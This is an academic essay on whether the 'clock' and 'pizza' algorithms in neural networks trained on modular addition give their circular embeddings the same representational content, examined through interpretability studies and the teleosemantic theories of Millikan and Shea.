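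McCracken and colleagues had already run a relevant test. They replaced the total of every first-layer unit with the best-fitting curve made only of first-order terms, also fitted the later layers with curves, and checked whether the network still answered every pair correctly. In both kinds of transformer, accuracy stayed perfect for a large share of the training settings they tried, so the second-order terms in the first layer are often unnecessary. But these networks have several circles, and one circle can compensate for the weak pairs of another, so the test can't show how each circle works alone.

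There is strong evidence that Model B is not a clean clock. Most of what its later layers receive is the sum of the embeddings. The evidence that Models A and B do the same thing with that sum is weaker.

### Whether the same shape means the same algorithm

Away from the disc's centre, each point identifies the two numbers that produced it, but not their order. Later layers could therefore use different methods to compute almost anything about the pair that doesn't depend on order. Two matching discs show that the later layers of both networks receive similar information in a similar arrangement, but not what those layers do with it.

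Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues offer a broader reason for counting the algorithms as one. They hypothesise that all four architectures approximate a single map, which takes a point on the torus to a point on the circle:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃).

Filling in the coordinates of E_a and E_b gives the trigonometric identities that define the clock. But an ideal clock and an ideal pizza both take two points on a circle to the direction of their sum, so both approximate this map. Agreement at this level follows from getting the sums right, so it doesn't show whether two networks take the same steps.

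The earlier paper by McCracken and colleagues, which shares its two lead authors with the December one, claimed that the networks share one algorithm at a different level of description. It modeled that algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 9 + 7 = 16 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, those with the first remainder are 1, 4, 7 and 10, and those with the second are 0, 4 and 8, so only 4 has both.

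The exact theorem does not help with a prime modulus such as 59, which has no factors other than 1 and itself. In the approximate version, each set consists of numbers that lie close together on one circle. The numbers nearest to 4 are 3 and 5 on the ordinary clock face, and 11 and 9 on the dial with k = 5. Only 4 is in both {3, 4, 5} and {11, 4, 9}. Intersecting these sets is another way to describe how the output layer combines the scores from several circles.

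McCracken and colleagues argued that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n. Their estimate, which treats the frequencies as random, gives four or five circles for n around 90, close to what they found in trained networks. The number also grew logarithmically in transformers trained on moduli up to 4,013.

This account explains how circles combine but leaves open how a network uses each one. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features their algorithm needs. They compare the algorithm to a search procedure that one programmer builds with a queue and another with a linked list. In an appendix, they place it at the most abstract of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, which describes what problem a system solves. Two systems can solve the same problem in different ways. The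 question about content concerns what the later layers do with one circle, so this kind of universality doesn't settle it.

### How a disc and a torus each add

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out in detail what happens after the disc. They studied networks that add the two inputs before anything else, so the phases match automatically. Their main example was a 512-unit network with a modulus of 23. As Yip and colleagues had found in transformers, each unit's output phase was twice its input phase, and the phases covered the circle evenly.

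They also changed the units' activation function after training. When they replaced ReLU with absolute values or squares, the network still answered every pair correctly. When each unit passed on its total unchanged or cubed it, accuracy fell to about 4 percent, which is chance with 23 answers. Squares and absolute values are the same for a number and its negative, but cubes and unchanged totals are not. The pizza algorithm needs later layers that treat opposite midpoints alike, so these results are what we would expect if the network used it.

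Squares also make the arithmetic easy to follow. If A is wa + φ and B is wb + ψ, the square of a simple neuron's total is

(cos A + cos B)² = cos² A + cos² B + 2 cos A · cos B.

The last term is the product of a function of *a* and a function of *b*. When the output layer combines the units in a group, this term raises the logit of *a* + *b*. The other two terms each depend on only one input. With matched phases, they raise the logits of 2*a* and 2*b*, which are usually wrong answers. He et al. prove that these false peaks are about half as high as the true one if every frequency is equally represented and the phases are evenly spread. For 1 + 3, the logit is highest at 4, with smaller peaks at 2 and 6.

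They call the process majority voting, because each unit's output contains errors that depend on the unit's phase, and most of these errors cancel when many units contribute. The false peaks at 2a and 2b don't cancel. They come from the pizza algorithm's dependence on the distance between a and b, which appears here as the factor cos²(w(a − b)/2).

In a torus network they can cancel too. McCracken and colleagues model each unit as adding most to the answer that matches the sum of its two preferred inputs. If the preferences for a and b vary independently and evenly, the terms that depend on one input average to zero across the group. The product remains and gives a logit proportional to

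cos w(a + b − c),

which is the clock's formula with no dependence on distance. The same averaging works for ReLU units. A torus network can therefore produce the scores of an ideal clock without any multiplication in its attention, and MLP-Concat has no attention at all.

This complicates the claim that clocks don't occur naturally. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reject a clock whose attention directly outputs the point at the angle w(a + b). If a clock is instead any process that multiplies the coordinates of the two embeddings and keeps only the result, a torus network is nearly a clock, except that it multiplies in the MLP rather than in attention. Nanda and colleagues had already found that attention supplied the products for only two of their network's five frequencies. Part of the dispute is therefore about where the multiplication happens.

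### Why a good fit is weak evidence

If a torus network can produce the same logits as a clock, then clock-like logits can't show that a network's attention composes rotations. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) show in *Grokking Can Be Steered* that a good fit to the pizza formula can mislead in the same way. They fitted artificial logits generated from each formula with the other formula, which explained 0.81 of the variance in both cases.

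This figure follows from the pizza's extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Across all distances, the factor averages 2/π and its square averages ½. The formulas therefore share (2/π)² / ½ = 8/π² of their variance, or about 0.81.

Sager and colleagues used two other tests. They first fitted the clock's formula, then measured how much more variance the pizza's formula explained. For artificial pizza logits the gain was 0.19, but in their trained networks it never exceeded 0.0012, about the same as for random noise. They also computed distance irrelevance, which was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every network they checked. Zhong and colleagues had classed networks below 0.6 as pizzas. Sager and colleagues concluded that none of their networks used the pizza algorithm.

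The test based on the gain in variance may also miss some pizza networks. In a pizza network whose accompanying circle has 0.4 times the weight of the main one, adding the pizza's formula would raise the explained variance by only about 0.0025, which is uncomfortably close to 0.0012. Distance irrelevance would still identify such a network as a pizza, so Sager and colleagues' conclusion holds.

However, Sager and colleagues' main networks were MLPs that received the two numbers side by side, as MLP-Concat does, and the torus account predicts that scores hardly depend on distance in such networks. Their finding is therefore not evidence against pizzas in networks that add the embeddings first, or for clocks in transformers. Sager and colleagues still cite Zhong and colleagues for the claim that different training conditions can produce different algorithms.

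They also distinguish an algorithm from the circuit that carries it out. In their experiments, changing the training method raised the effective number of units in use from about 154 to 254 out of 256, but the network still computed the sum in the same way. By that standard, two networks can use the same algorithm without having matching units, as long as their units together perform the same computation.

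### Which contrast survives

The clock and the pizza still serve as idealised cases, but MLP-Add and MLP-Concat are a better pair for anyone who wants the example to come from trained networks. The disc and the torus differ clearly on every measure in the table's source. The networks also use their embeddings differently, since the later layers of MLP-Add respond only to the sum of the two positions, while those of MLP-Concat respond to each position separately.

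The pair is useful only if the embeddings are circular in both networks. For MLP-Concat, the torus is good evidence that they are. Each unit's total is a weighted sum of the entries of E_a and E_b. If different units receive cos(wa + φ) with different phases, some weighted sums of the entries of E_a must equal cos wa and sin wa. So the embeddings must already contain the circle, although it could be stretched into an ellipse.

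Plots of embeddings support this. McCracken and colleagues show circles in what appears to be a network of this kind, with a modulus of 91. They also offer an explanation for the looping curves that Zhong and colleagues found in some embeddings. A plot that takes its two axes from circles with different frequencies shows such a curve, even though the embeddings contain both circles. If this explanation is generally true, the figure of 34 percent understates how many one-layer transformers contain circles.

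*Beyond Neural Collapse* reports circular embeddings in another network, with a modulus of 97, that receives its two inputs side by side. It also gives a reason to expect the same circle in networks that use it differently. In its explanation, the output circle forms first, and the training signal that reaches the embeddings lies in that circle's plane. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unused weights, removes whatever lies outside the plane, and the correct answers pull the embeddings into equal spacing within it.

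Spreading the numbers over many dimensions would separate the answers better, but *Beyond Neural Collapse* calculates that this advantage stays bounded as n grows, while the reduction in weight size from using a circle grows in proportion to n. The theory is idealised because it assumes that the output weights lie in one plane, whereas trained networks usually have several circles. If the theory is broadly right, the circle comes from the structure of the answers and the pressure to keep weights small. Neither depends on whether the next layer adds the embeddings or keeps them separate, so finding the same circle in two networks is not evidence that they use it in the same way.

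One drawback of the new pair is that the researchers chose the wiring that makes MLP-Add and MLP-Concat use their embeddings differently, whereas Model B was supposed to have learned its different use during training. The contrast is also milder than the one between an ideal clock and an ideal pizza, because both networks are built from simple neurons and the disc is a flattened torus. The difference still affects what each network can get right, since only MLP-Concat can tell exactly opposite pairs apart on a single circle.

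## The view that whatever uses a state fixes its content

Ruth Millikan's theory of content is a leading version of the view that a state's content depends on what uses it, its consumer. The theory seems to give the circles of a clock network and a pizza network the same content, even though the layers that use them work differently. In both networks, E_a represents that an operand, one of the two numbers to be added, is a. For Millikan, content depends on what has to be true for the consumer to succeed, and this can be the same for consumers that work in different ways.

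### Functions and success conditions

Millikan first set out the theory in 1984, starting from biology. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) describes the proper function of a type of thing, very roughly, as whatever things of that type have done that explains why they keep being reproduced. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts, so pumping is the heart's proper function. A thing may seldom perform its proper function. In Millikan's example, the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

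A representation has a consumer with its own proper function. The consumer reacts to the representation, and this reaction helps it perform that function only if some condition holds. For a representation that describes how things are, that condition is its content. Millikan's example is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief guides a person to the closet, which helps keep off the rain only if there is an umbrella there.

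Millikan adds that the success must come about "in accord with design", so a representation can be wrong even when things turn out well. Suppose there is no umbrella in the closet, but while searching it the person finds a raincoat and stays dry. The belief was still false, because it led to success only by luck.

### The bee dance

Millikan's best-known example is the honeybee dance. A bee that has found nectar dances for the others in the hive. The angle between its dance and the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun, and the number of waggles indicates the distance. The dancer is the producer and the bees that watch it are the consumers. A dance at 40 degrees sends the watching bees off at 40 degrees from the direction of the sun. Their job is to reach nectar, and flying that way achieves it only if there is nectar in that direction, so the dance represents that there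 is nectar in that direction.

Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, uses invented numbers to show that a dance's content depends on how the watching bees, its consumers, respond. Suppose they respond to three waggles by flying 100 metres before they start to search. Three waggles then represent nectar at 100 metres. If the bees had instead evolved to fly 60 metres, and dancers had made three waggles often enough when there was nectar at 60 metres, the same dance would have represented nectar at 60 metres. The content changes because the consumers' response needs a different condition to succeed.

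Many representations are usually caused by something other than what they represent. This is a difficulty for the simpler theory that a state represents whatever usually causes it. An animal that fails to avoid a predator may die, so alarm calls are worth giving even on slight evidence. Even if rustling leaves set off most of the calls, the calls represent danger, because fleeing is useful only when there is danger.

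Another difficulty comes from bacteria that contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of course notes on Millikan's 1989 paper, describes the case. Magnetic north causes the magnets to point as they do, so a causal theory suggests that they represent north. But north is of no use to the bacteria. They swim where the magnets point, and this helped their ancestors by taking them away from oxygen-rich water, which is poisonous to them. On Millikan's theory, the magnets represent the direction of safer water, although the oxygen has no effect on the magnets.

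However, a different response doesn't always bring a different content. David Papineau, who holds a similar theory, discusses the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in *Teleosemantics*. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Each call represents the circumstance in which the response to it would help the monkeys survive. A second troop might respond to the leopard call by squeezing into narrow gaps between rocks. That response would also help only when there is a leopard, so the call would have the same content in both troops.

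The clock and pizza embeddings have different contents if the two networks are like the bees with the changed distances, and the same contents if they are like the monkeys with the changed escape route.

### What E_a represents in each network

To apply the theory to a trained network, we first have to give its layers proper functions. Evolution did not shape them, but Millikan allows selection by genes, culture or learning in a later reply that Polo Camacho and Symons quote in *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation*. Training is at least similar to learning. Each step changes the weights in a direction that reduces error, and weight decay shrinks those that don't help. The remaining large weights are large because they contributed to right answers. We can therefore say that the job of the later layers is to give the right sum the highest logit.

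One could object that training modifies a single network, whereas Millikan defines proper functions for things that get copied. If this objection succeeds, the theory gives the embeddings no content in either network, so it still wouldn't give them different contents.

Here the consumer of E_a is everything after the embedding layer, although one could choose a smaller part. In the clock, the consumer multiplies the coordinates of E_a by those of E_b, which rotates one point through the angle of the other. In the pizza, it averages E_a with E_b and doubles the angle of the midpoint. In both cases the consumer's job is to produce the right sum, and we can find the condition its success depends on by asking what happens when the embedding is wrong.

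Suppose the sum is 9 + 7 on the clock face, so the right answer is 4, but a fault in the embedding layer produces E_10 instead of E_9. The clock adds 300 and 210 degrees to get 510, which is a full turn plus 150 degrees, so it answers 5. The pizza takes the midpoint of 10 and 7, which is at 255 degrees, and doubles it. This also gives 510 degrees, so it answers 5 too. That answer would be right if the first operand were 10 and wrong if it were any other number on the clock face, because changing one number in a sum always changes the answer. E_10 therefore represents that the operand is 10, and in this case it misrepresents a 9.

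If a second fault replaces E_7 with E_6, the two errors cancel, and both networks add 10 and 6 to get the right answer, 4. Both embeddings are still false, just as the belief about the umbrella was. The networks succeed, but not in the way that explains why training kept their weights.

On this reading, the two networks are like the two troops of monkeys. One rotates and the other averages, but each response leads to the right sum only if the operand is a. So the embeddings have the same content even though their consumers work differently.

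A change like the one Shea imagines in the bees would also change what a point on the circle represents. Suppose a network places every number one step further back, so that 10 rather than 9 sits at 270 degrees, and its output layer compensates for the shift. The later layers would then succeed with the point at 270 degrees only if the operand was 10, so that point would represent 10. This could happen with either the clock or the pizza algorithm, because the content depends on which operand the later layers need in order to succeed, and whether the network rotates or averages does not determine that.

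### Content and the other conditions for success

Other conditions have to hold besides the one that E_a represents. For example, the bees reach the nectar only if their wings work and no storm blows them off course. Millikan calls the conditions that help explain past successes Normal conditions, with a capital letter because they need not be common. If content included all of them, every dance would represent that the bees' wings work.

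Millikan separates content from the other conditions by how the conditions vary. In a 1984 passage that Shea quotes, she requires that changes to a representation correspond to changes in the condition it represents. If a dance is 10 degrees further from the vertical, the nectar has to be 10 degrees further from the sun, but the bees' wings have to work just the same. Only the nectar's location changes with the dance, so only the location distinguishes the content of one dance from that of another.

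The same test works for most of what the networks need. Moving one step round the circle, from E_9 to E_10, changes the operand the later layers need from 9 to 10. Either way, the network needs a working output layer and a correct embedding of the other number. These are Normal conditions for success in both networks, but E_a doesn't represent them.

The pizza algorithm has one Normal condition that the clock lacks. On a single circle, the pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are exactly opposite. This condition does vary with the embedding, since the other number must not be 7 with E_1 and must not be 8 with E_2. By the test of matching changes alone, E_1 in a pizza might represent that the operand is 1 and that the other number isn't 7, while in a clock it would represent only that the operand is 1.

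Millikan's definition from 1995 suggests an answer, since she describes the truth condition as one to which a representation "adapts its interpreters". The later layers respond to E_1 by moving the answer one place on from the other number, which suits an operand of 1. Nothing in this response suits the fact that the other number isn't 7, even though the pizza algorithm fails when it is. The extra condition therefore looks more like the bees' need for calm weather than like the location of the nectar. This reading seems better, although it relies on what a response suits, which is less exact than the test of matching changes.

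A rule that matches changes also covers states that have never occurred. Perhaps no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees, but such a dance would still represent nectar at 84 degrees from the sun. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, calls the function of such an item a derived proper function, because it comes from the function of the device that produces the item. The new dance gets its function from the history of the bees' way of dancing and responding.

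The view needs this extension to cover midpoint vectors. When n is a prime such as 59, no two pairs of numbers share a midpoint, ignoring order. So if training leaves out a pair in both orders, its midpoint is new when the network first receives that pair. The midpoint still has content, because the layers that produce and use midpoints have a history of doing so by one rule. On the clock face, the later layers succeed with the midpoint of 1 and 3 only if the sum is 4. The same is true of the midpoint of 9 and 7, so both midpoints represent that the sum is 4.

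### More finely described jobs

Someone who thinks the two circles differ in content could reply that "produce the right sum" is too coarse a description of what their consumers do. Attention uses the embeddings first, and it performs a rotation in an ideal clock but takes an average in a pizza. If the content of E_a depends on these more specific operations, perhaps it represents a rotation in one network and a position in the other.

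This reply faces a difficulty if E_a is supposed to describe something. Suppose the job of attention in the pizza algorithm is only to average whatever vectors it receives. It can average E_10 and E_7 successfully even when the first operand is really 9. Its success doesn't depend on what the operand is, so there is nothing for E_10 to misrepresent. The same is true if the clock's job is only to rotate. We could make success depend on the operand by saying that the job is to produce the average for the actual operands, but then success again requires the operand to be a, and the two circles have the same contents.

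A better version of the reply draws on Millikan's view that representations can direct as well as describe. She borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a list of groceries serves either as a shopping list or as an inventory. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list, and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan argues that simple signals often do both jobs at once, and she calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. For example, a hen's food call has two different contents, because it both describes where there is food and directs the chicks to come and eat.

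A defender of different contents could therefore say that E_a describes the same thing in both networks but directs different operations. In the clock, it directs attention to rotate the other point by the angle wa. In the pizza, it directs attention to produce the midpoint of the two points. For 9 + 7, the first instruction leads to a point on the edge of the dial at 120 degrees, and the second to a point inside it at 240 degrees. Attention can malfunction and fail to carry out either instruction, so this version avoids the difficulty about error.

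Whether Millikan's theory supports these instructions depends on which effects belong to the function of E_a. Training kept the averaging because it helped produce the right sum, so we can describe that function as guiding the later layers to an average or to a sum. If we describe it in terms of sums, the instruction in both networks is to raise the logit of the number a places on from the other operand.

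Millikan's treatment of the bees supports the coarser description. She mentions evidence that a watching bee has a mental map of its surroundings and that the dance first causes it to mark the nectar on this map. She still classes the dance as a signal that both describes and directs, without giving it the further content "mark your map here". If some bees used a map and others flew straight from the dance, her account suggests that the dance would direct both kinds to the same place. By analogy, rotating and averaging are intermediate steps towards the sum, and E_a need not represent either of them. A defender of different contents can disagree with her, but then needs a separate reason for counting intermediate steps.

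### Whether consumers also need information

In 2007, Shea developed a point that Peter Godfrey-Smith had raised in 1996, objecting that Millikan's theory makes some explanations empty. We often explain success by saying that a representation was true, as when we say that bees found nectar because the dance was accurate. But if "accurate" means only that the condition for success was met, this is like saying that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning the power to put people to sleep.

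Shea's remedy was to add a condition about where the representation comes from. Artiga explains the proposal in detail in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*. What a state represents must still be the condition for the consumer's success, but it must also be more likely to obtain when the state occurs than when it doesn't, for a common natural reason. The dance would then represent nectar at 100 metres partly because such dances correlate with nectar at that distance. Since this correlation isn't defined by success, Shea thought it would restore the explanation.

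Millikan replied that we can explain success by truth without mentioning this kind of information. Artiga defends her by pointing out that, on her theory, content depends on past successes, while the success we want to explain is present. He compares content to an adaptation. Elephants' tusks are adaptations because they helped elephants in the past, even though poachers now kill elephants for them. Likewise, giving a dance its content doesn't imply that today's flight will succeed.

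This removes the strict circularity. A sceptic could still object that calling the dance accurate only groups today's flight with earlier ones that succeeded. Artiga replies that a new dance may have no earlier flights of exactly that kind, so calling it accurate does more than that. The same applies to a network that answers 9 + 7 correctly without having trained on it. Calling both embeddings and the midpoint accurate means that the rule that worked for other pairs also worked for this one.

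Artiga also doubts that Shea's condition helps. Male fireflies of one species respond to their females' flashes, but females of a predatory species imitate the flashes and eat the males that come. The state that a flash causes in a male's brain raises the probability that a mate is present and the probability that a predator is, so it carries information about both, and that information alone can't explain why approaching succeeds. False representations also carry the same information as true ones of the same type. Shea could answer that his condition is meant to work together with the condition for success, but the weight he places on information is then harder to assess.

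The dispute makes no difference for the two circles. When the network works properly, the embedding layer produces E_9 when and only when the token is 9, so E_9 carries information about the operand in both the clock and the pizza. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, had already argued that both the inputs and the outputs of a trained network help to determine the content of its states. Adding the inputs to Millikan's theory gives another reason to say that E_9 represents an operand of 9 in both networks.

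### Whether success conditions settle a single content

Jerry Fodor raised a different objection in 1990, that selection can't settle exactly what a state represents. Polo Camacho and Symons illustrate it with a coyote that detects a rabbit. The coyote's state might represent a rabbit, a fluffy rabbit-like object or a set of undetached rabbit parts. Chasing rabbits fed the coyote's ancestors, but whenever they caught a rabbit they also caught something fluffy and a set of rabbit parts.

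Millikan again replied by looking at the consumer. A coyote may chase a plush toy, but chasing toys never fed its ancestors, so its state doesn't represent fluffy things in general. This reply works when the candidate contents can occur separately and only one of them helps the consumer. It doesn't work for undetached rabbit parts, because a rabbit is never present without them.

The embeddings have the second kind of problem. The later layers succeed with E_9 only if the first operand is 9. The first operand is 9 exactly when the right answer is nine places after the second operand, and exactly when the first operand is three places short of a full turn of the clock face. In every possible sum, these conditions are either all true or all false, so training could not favour one over the others. Examining the consumer more closely doesn't help either, because if its success depends on one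 of the conditions, it depends on all of them.

A defender of Millikan could accept this result. Bergman argues that some representations are indeterminate in content, and that this is no more disastrous for theories like Millikan's than vagueness is for language. We can call a man bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins. Similarly, E_9 could represent something about the first operand even if there is no fact about which of the equivalent conditions it represents.

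Indeterminacy of this kind wouldn't distinguish the two circles, because every candidate that fits E_9 in the clock also fits it in the pizza. The choice between a coarse and a fine description of the consumer's job is more serious. Under the coarse description, E_a directs both networks to the same sum, while under the fine one it directs the clock to rotate and the pizza to average. If this choice is also indeterminate, there is no fact about whether the two circles direct the same thing, even though they describe the same operand.

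## The view that content comes from structure the system exploits

Shea agrees with Millikan that content depends on what explains success, but he asks which relations between a system's internal states and the world help explain how the whole system succeeds. He doesn't rely on a consumer with a job of its own, because one state in a brain often feeds several processes, some of which feed back into it, and it can be hard to say which part is its consumer. On his view, to find the content of a circle of embeddings, we need to know which part of its geometry the later layers use.

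Success here means performing a task function, which Shea defines as an outcome that a system achieves reliably in varied circumstances. The outcome must also have been favoured by natural selection or learning, have helped the organism survive, or be what someone designed the system to produce. Giving the right sum is a task function of a network trained on modular addition.

Internal states can help a system succeed at a task in two ways. A state can correlate with something relevant to the task, as E_9 correlates with an operand of 9. Relations among states can also mirror relations among things that matter to the task, which is called a structural correspondence.

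### Place cells

The main example of an exploited correspondence in Shea's book comes from place cells in the rat's hippocampus. Each place cell fires when the rat is in one part of its surroundings, such as the top right corner of a box. A rat could learn to pull a lever in that corner by linking the lever to that cell, without using any relation between cells, so place cells are useful before they form a map. The cells for neighbouring places also do not sit next to each other in the brain.

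The map also depends on a relation between cells, co-activation. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, perhaps because the rat has often walked from one place to the other. When the rat rests or is about to set off, its place cells fire in sequences that match routes through the box, and some of these routes end where it expects food. In a simplified model, several sequences run and the rat follows the shortest, which gives it a short route because cells that activate each other correspond to places that are close together. This match between co-activation and closeness helps to explain how the rat reaches food from many starting points. Shea concludes that the co-activation of two place cells represents that their places are close together.

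To state the conditions exactly, let V be a relation among vehicles, H a relation among things in the world, and f a mapping from the vehicles to those things. There is a structural correspondence if, for every pair of vehicles,

V(v₁, v₂) holds exactly when H(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds.

The pebbles on Horse Guards Parade meet this condition, so Shea adds others. A correspondence is exploitable if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to V, and if H and the things it relates matter to the system's task functions. An exploitable correspondence fixes content if it also directly explains how an algorithm that uses V performs the task. When V holds between two vehicles, it then represents that H holds between the corresponding things.

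The word "directly" excludes correspondences that help explain behavior only through another correspondence. Suppose co-activation also mirrored differences in brightness between places. Brightness could explain the rat's choice of route only because it correlated with distance, so co-activation would still represent distance.

### The relation each algorithm uses

Addition relates three numbers, so the relation on the circle has to hold among three points. Shea notes that his definition extends to such relations and to operations.

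The clock algorithm uses a relation among three points, E_a, E_b and E_c, that holds when the rotation taking E_0 to E_b also takes E_a to E_c. This happens exactly when a + b = c. On a clock face, for example, the 90-degree turn that takes 0 to 3 also takes 1 to 4.

The pizza algorithm uses the line through the centre of the circle and the midpoint of E_a and E_b. E_a, E_b and E_c are in the right relation when E_c is the mirror image of E_0 in that line, because E_0 is at the top of the dial and its reflection is at twice the line's angle. For 1 and 3, the line is at 60 degrees, so the mirror image of 0 is at 120 degrees, the position of 4.

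This relation also holds exactly when a + b = c, except for directly opposite pairs, which have no such line. For all other pairs, the rotation and the reflection therefore pick out the same sets of three points.

They still have different effects on processing. Suppose a fault doubles the length of E_1 without changing its direction, and the sum is 1 + 3. The clock multiplies coordinates, so its result is twice as long but still lies at 120 degrees, and the answer is still 4. In the pizza, the longer vector pulls the midpoint towards itself, from 60 degrees to about 49. Doubling that angle gives about 98 degrees, and the nearest answer is 3. Unlike the clock, the pizza gives the right answer only if the two embeddings have similar lengths.

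### One content or two

On Shea's definition, V represents H, the relation on the world's side of the correspondence. We find V by asking what the processing responds to, and H by asking what explains success. The later layers respond to a rotation in one network and to a line in the other, so V differs. But both networks succeed by giving the right sum, and the same relation among numbers, a + b = c, explains their success. By this argument, the two circles have the same content.

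A defender of two contents could describe H more finely. A turn of 90 degrees corresponds to adding 3, which can be done to any number. A line through a midpoint corresponds to the relation between pairs with the same sum, such as 1 and 3 and the pair 9 and 7. These arithmetical relations differ, and each fits the steps of its own algorithm more closely than a + b = c does.

However, both follow from the facts about which numbers add up to which, and each network succeeds only at giving sums. A similar choice arises for a state in the parietal cortex that becomes more active as a person perceives more objects, tones or flashes. We could say it represents the number of tones when the person listens and the number of objects when the person looks. Shea holds that it represents number in both cases and that another state records the kind of thing. Representing number in both cases better explains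 how people can compare a number of tones with a number of objects.

The comparison isn't exact, because the parietal state belongs to one brain and the circles belong to two networks. But a common content is useful here too, because it explains why producing E_10 instead of E_9 leads both networks to the same wrong answer. Shea also accepts that when several correspondences explain success equally well, the content is indeterminate between them. If the finer descriptions of H explained as much as the coarser one, he could say there is no fact about which of them a circle represents.

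### Whether the two circles are one vehicle

One might instead deny that the networks contain the same vehicle. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, argued that what counts as a vehicle depends partly on facts outside the system. His example is a device that takes shapes in two input areas. It cuts each shape in the first area into as many parts as there are shapes in the second, and cuts each shape in the second into as many parts as there are shapes in the first. It then merges the parts in pairs. Suppose the first area shows two shapes that cover 6 square centimetres in total, and the second shows three that cover 9. Each set becomes six parts, and the output is six shapes that cover 15 square centimetres. The device has both multiplied 2 by 3 and added 6 to 9.

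Shea argues that which calculation the device performs depends on what people use it for. They could use it to teach children to multiply or to show how much ink two patterns need. For teaching multiplication, the number of shapes matters, and small differences in their areas don't. Working out the ink depends on the areas, so the borders between shapes don't matter. The device works the same way in both uses, but each use divides its states into vehicles differently. The vehicles are still physical features of the device, and its use determines which features count.

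The argument is persuasive about the device, but it doesn't distinguish the two circles. The outside fact in the example is the task, which the clock and pizza networks share. They differ internally, in their later layers. One network with two tasks would match the device more closely. For example, a circle of four points can be used for addition modulo 4 or, if people relabel the points, for multiplication modulo 5. Its contents change with the task, although the points don't move.

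In his 2018 book, Shea added a distinction between vehicles and syntactic types, which applies better to the circles. The letters "barn" mean a farm building in English and "child" in Swedish. He says the vehicle is the same in both languages but belongs to two syntactic types because people process it differently. Similarly, one pattern of firing in the brain might represent a location during one task and a past event during another. Within a system, vehicles of the same syntactic type always share their content.

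Shea identifies vehicles by the physical properties that matter to processing, and these differ slightly between the two networks. The example of the doubled E_1 shows that the relative length of an embedding affects the pizza's answer but not the clock's. On a strict reading, then, "one geometry, two uses" describes two vehicles. On a looser reading, the circle could be one vehicle that belongs to two syntactic types, by analogy with "barn".

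If we accept this, we would no longer have one vehicle with two consumers, which changes the choice between vehicle and consumer. The disagreement would then be about which features of the embeddings carry content. The two circles could still have the same content, since different vehicles can represent the same thing, as "nine" and "9" do.

### What exploiting a correspondence requires

All of this assumes that the networks exploit a structural correspondence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) sets out what is needed to show this for a language model. For example, the states that colour words produce in such models partly mirror the similarities between the colours. This could be a by-product, because the ways people use "turquoise" and "navy" in text may already mirror how the colours are related. The model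 might then exploit only the match between its states and patterns of word use.

Williams builds on Shea's account and proposes two tests. The first is causal sensitivity, which requires that the relation among internal states affect later processing. As suggestive evidence, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. The models in it named Warsaw as the capital of Poland by adding a vector to an internal state. When the researchers added the same vector in prompts about other countries, it moved the answer from China towards Beijing and from Somalia towards Mogadishu, although it had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

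The second test, success relevance, requires that success depend on how well the internal relation matches the one in the world. Researchers could apply it by adjusting the internal geometry towards each of two rival structures and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. For example, a model's states might mirror which city is each country's capital, or only which names often occur together in text. The two structures probably differ for Australia, since texts may well mention Sydney more often than Canberra.

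An ideal clock and an ideal pizza both pass the first test, since moving a point round the circle changes their answers. Both also do worse when the circle matches addition less closely, so they pass the second test in part. But no adjustment could show that the circle mirrors addition with n = 12 rather than, for example, moving through the months of the year, because the two have exactly the same form. Williams acknowledges that the test works only when the rival structures differ somewhere.

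The task has to rule out the months, but how to describe the task is open to dispute. According to Williams, a model trained only to predict text has the task of producing probable words, whether or not they are true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and people kept writing "Warsaw", such a model would still succeed by producing "Warsaw".

A network trained on a table of sums is in a similar position. If the researchers had entered 9 + 7 = 5 by mistake, training would have favoured 5. If training alone determines the network's task, that task is to match the table. But Shea also counts deliberate design as a source of task functions, and the researchers built the networks to add, so on his account 5 could still be an error. Either description of the task applies equally to both networks.

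### Whether distinct labels would have served

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory distinguishes three formats. In a nominal format, the vehicles are labels whose relations mirror nothing relevant. In an analogue format, their arrangement mirrors some structure in the world. A structural format also requires that computations act directly on the relations between vehicles. Mallory argues that attention in language models can act on these relations because it computes dot products between embeddings.

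A network that stored a separate answer for each pair of numbers would need embeddings only as labels. It would have no answer for pairs it hadn't seen, whereas the network of Nanda and colleagues could add the numbers in such pairs. The clock and pizza algorithms also use the positions of the points, so their embeddings are at least analogue.

It is harder to show that the embeddings are structural representations. Bee dances also have an orderly arrangement, but Shea denies that they are structural representations, because a bee responds to one dance at a time and does not use the relations between dances.

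Adding takes two embeddings at once, but the obvious relation between E_a and E_b, the angle between them, does not solve this problem. Their dot product, cos w(a − b), measures that angle, which gives the difference between the numbers but does not determine their sum. On the clock face, 1 and 3 are 60 degrees apart and so are 2 and 4, but their sums are 4 and 6. In the pizza algorithm, the angle between the embeddings affects the logits only by shortening the midpoint, which makes the answer less reliable. To find the sum, a network has to use each point's position relative to a fixed direction, that of E_0.

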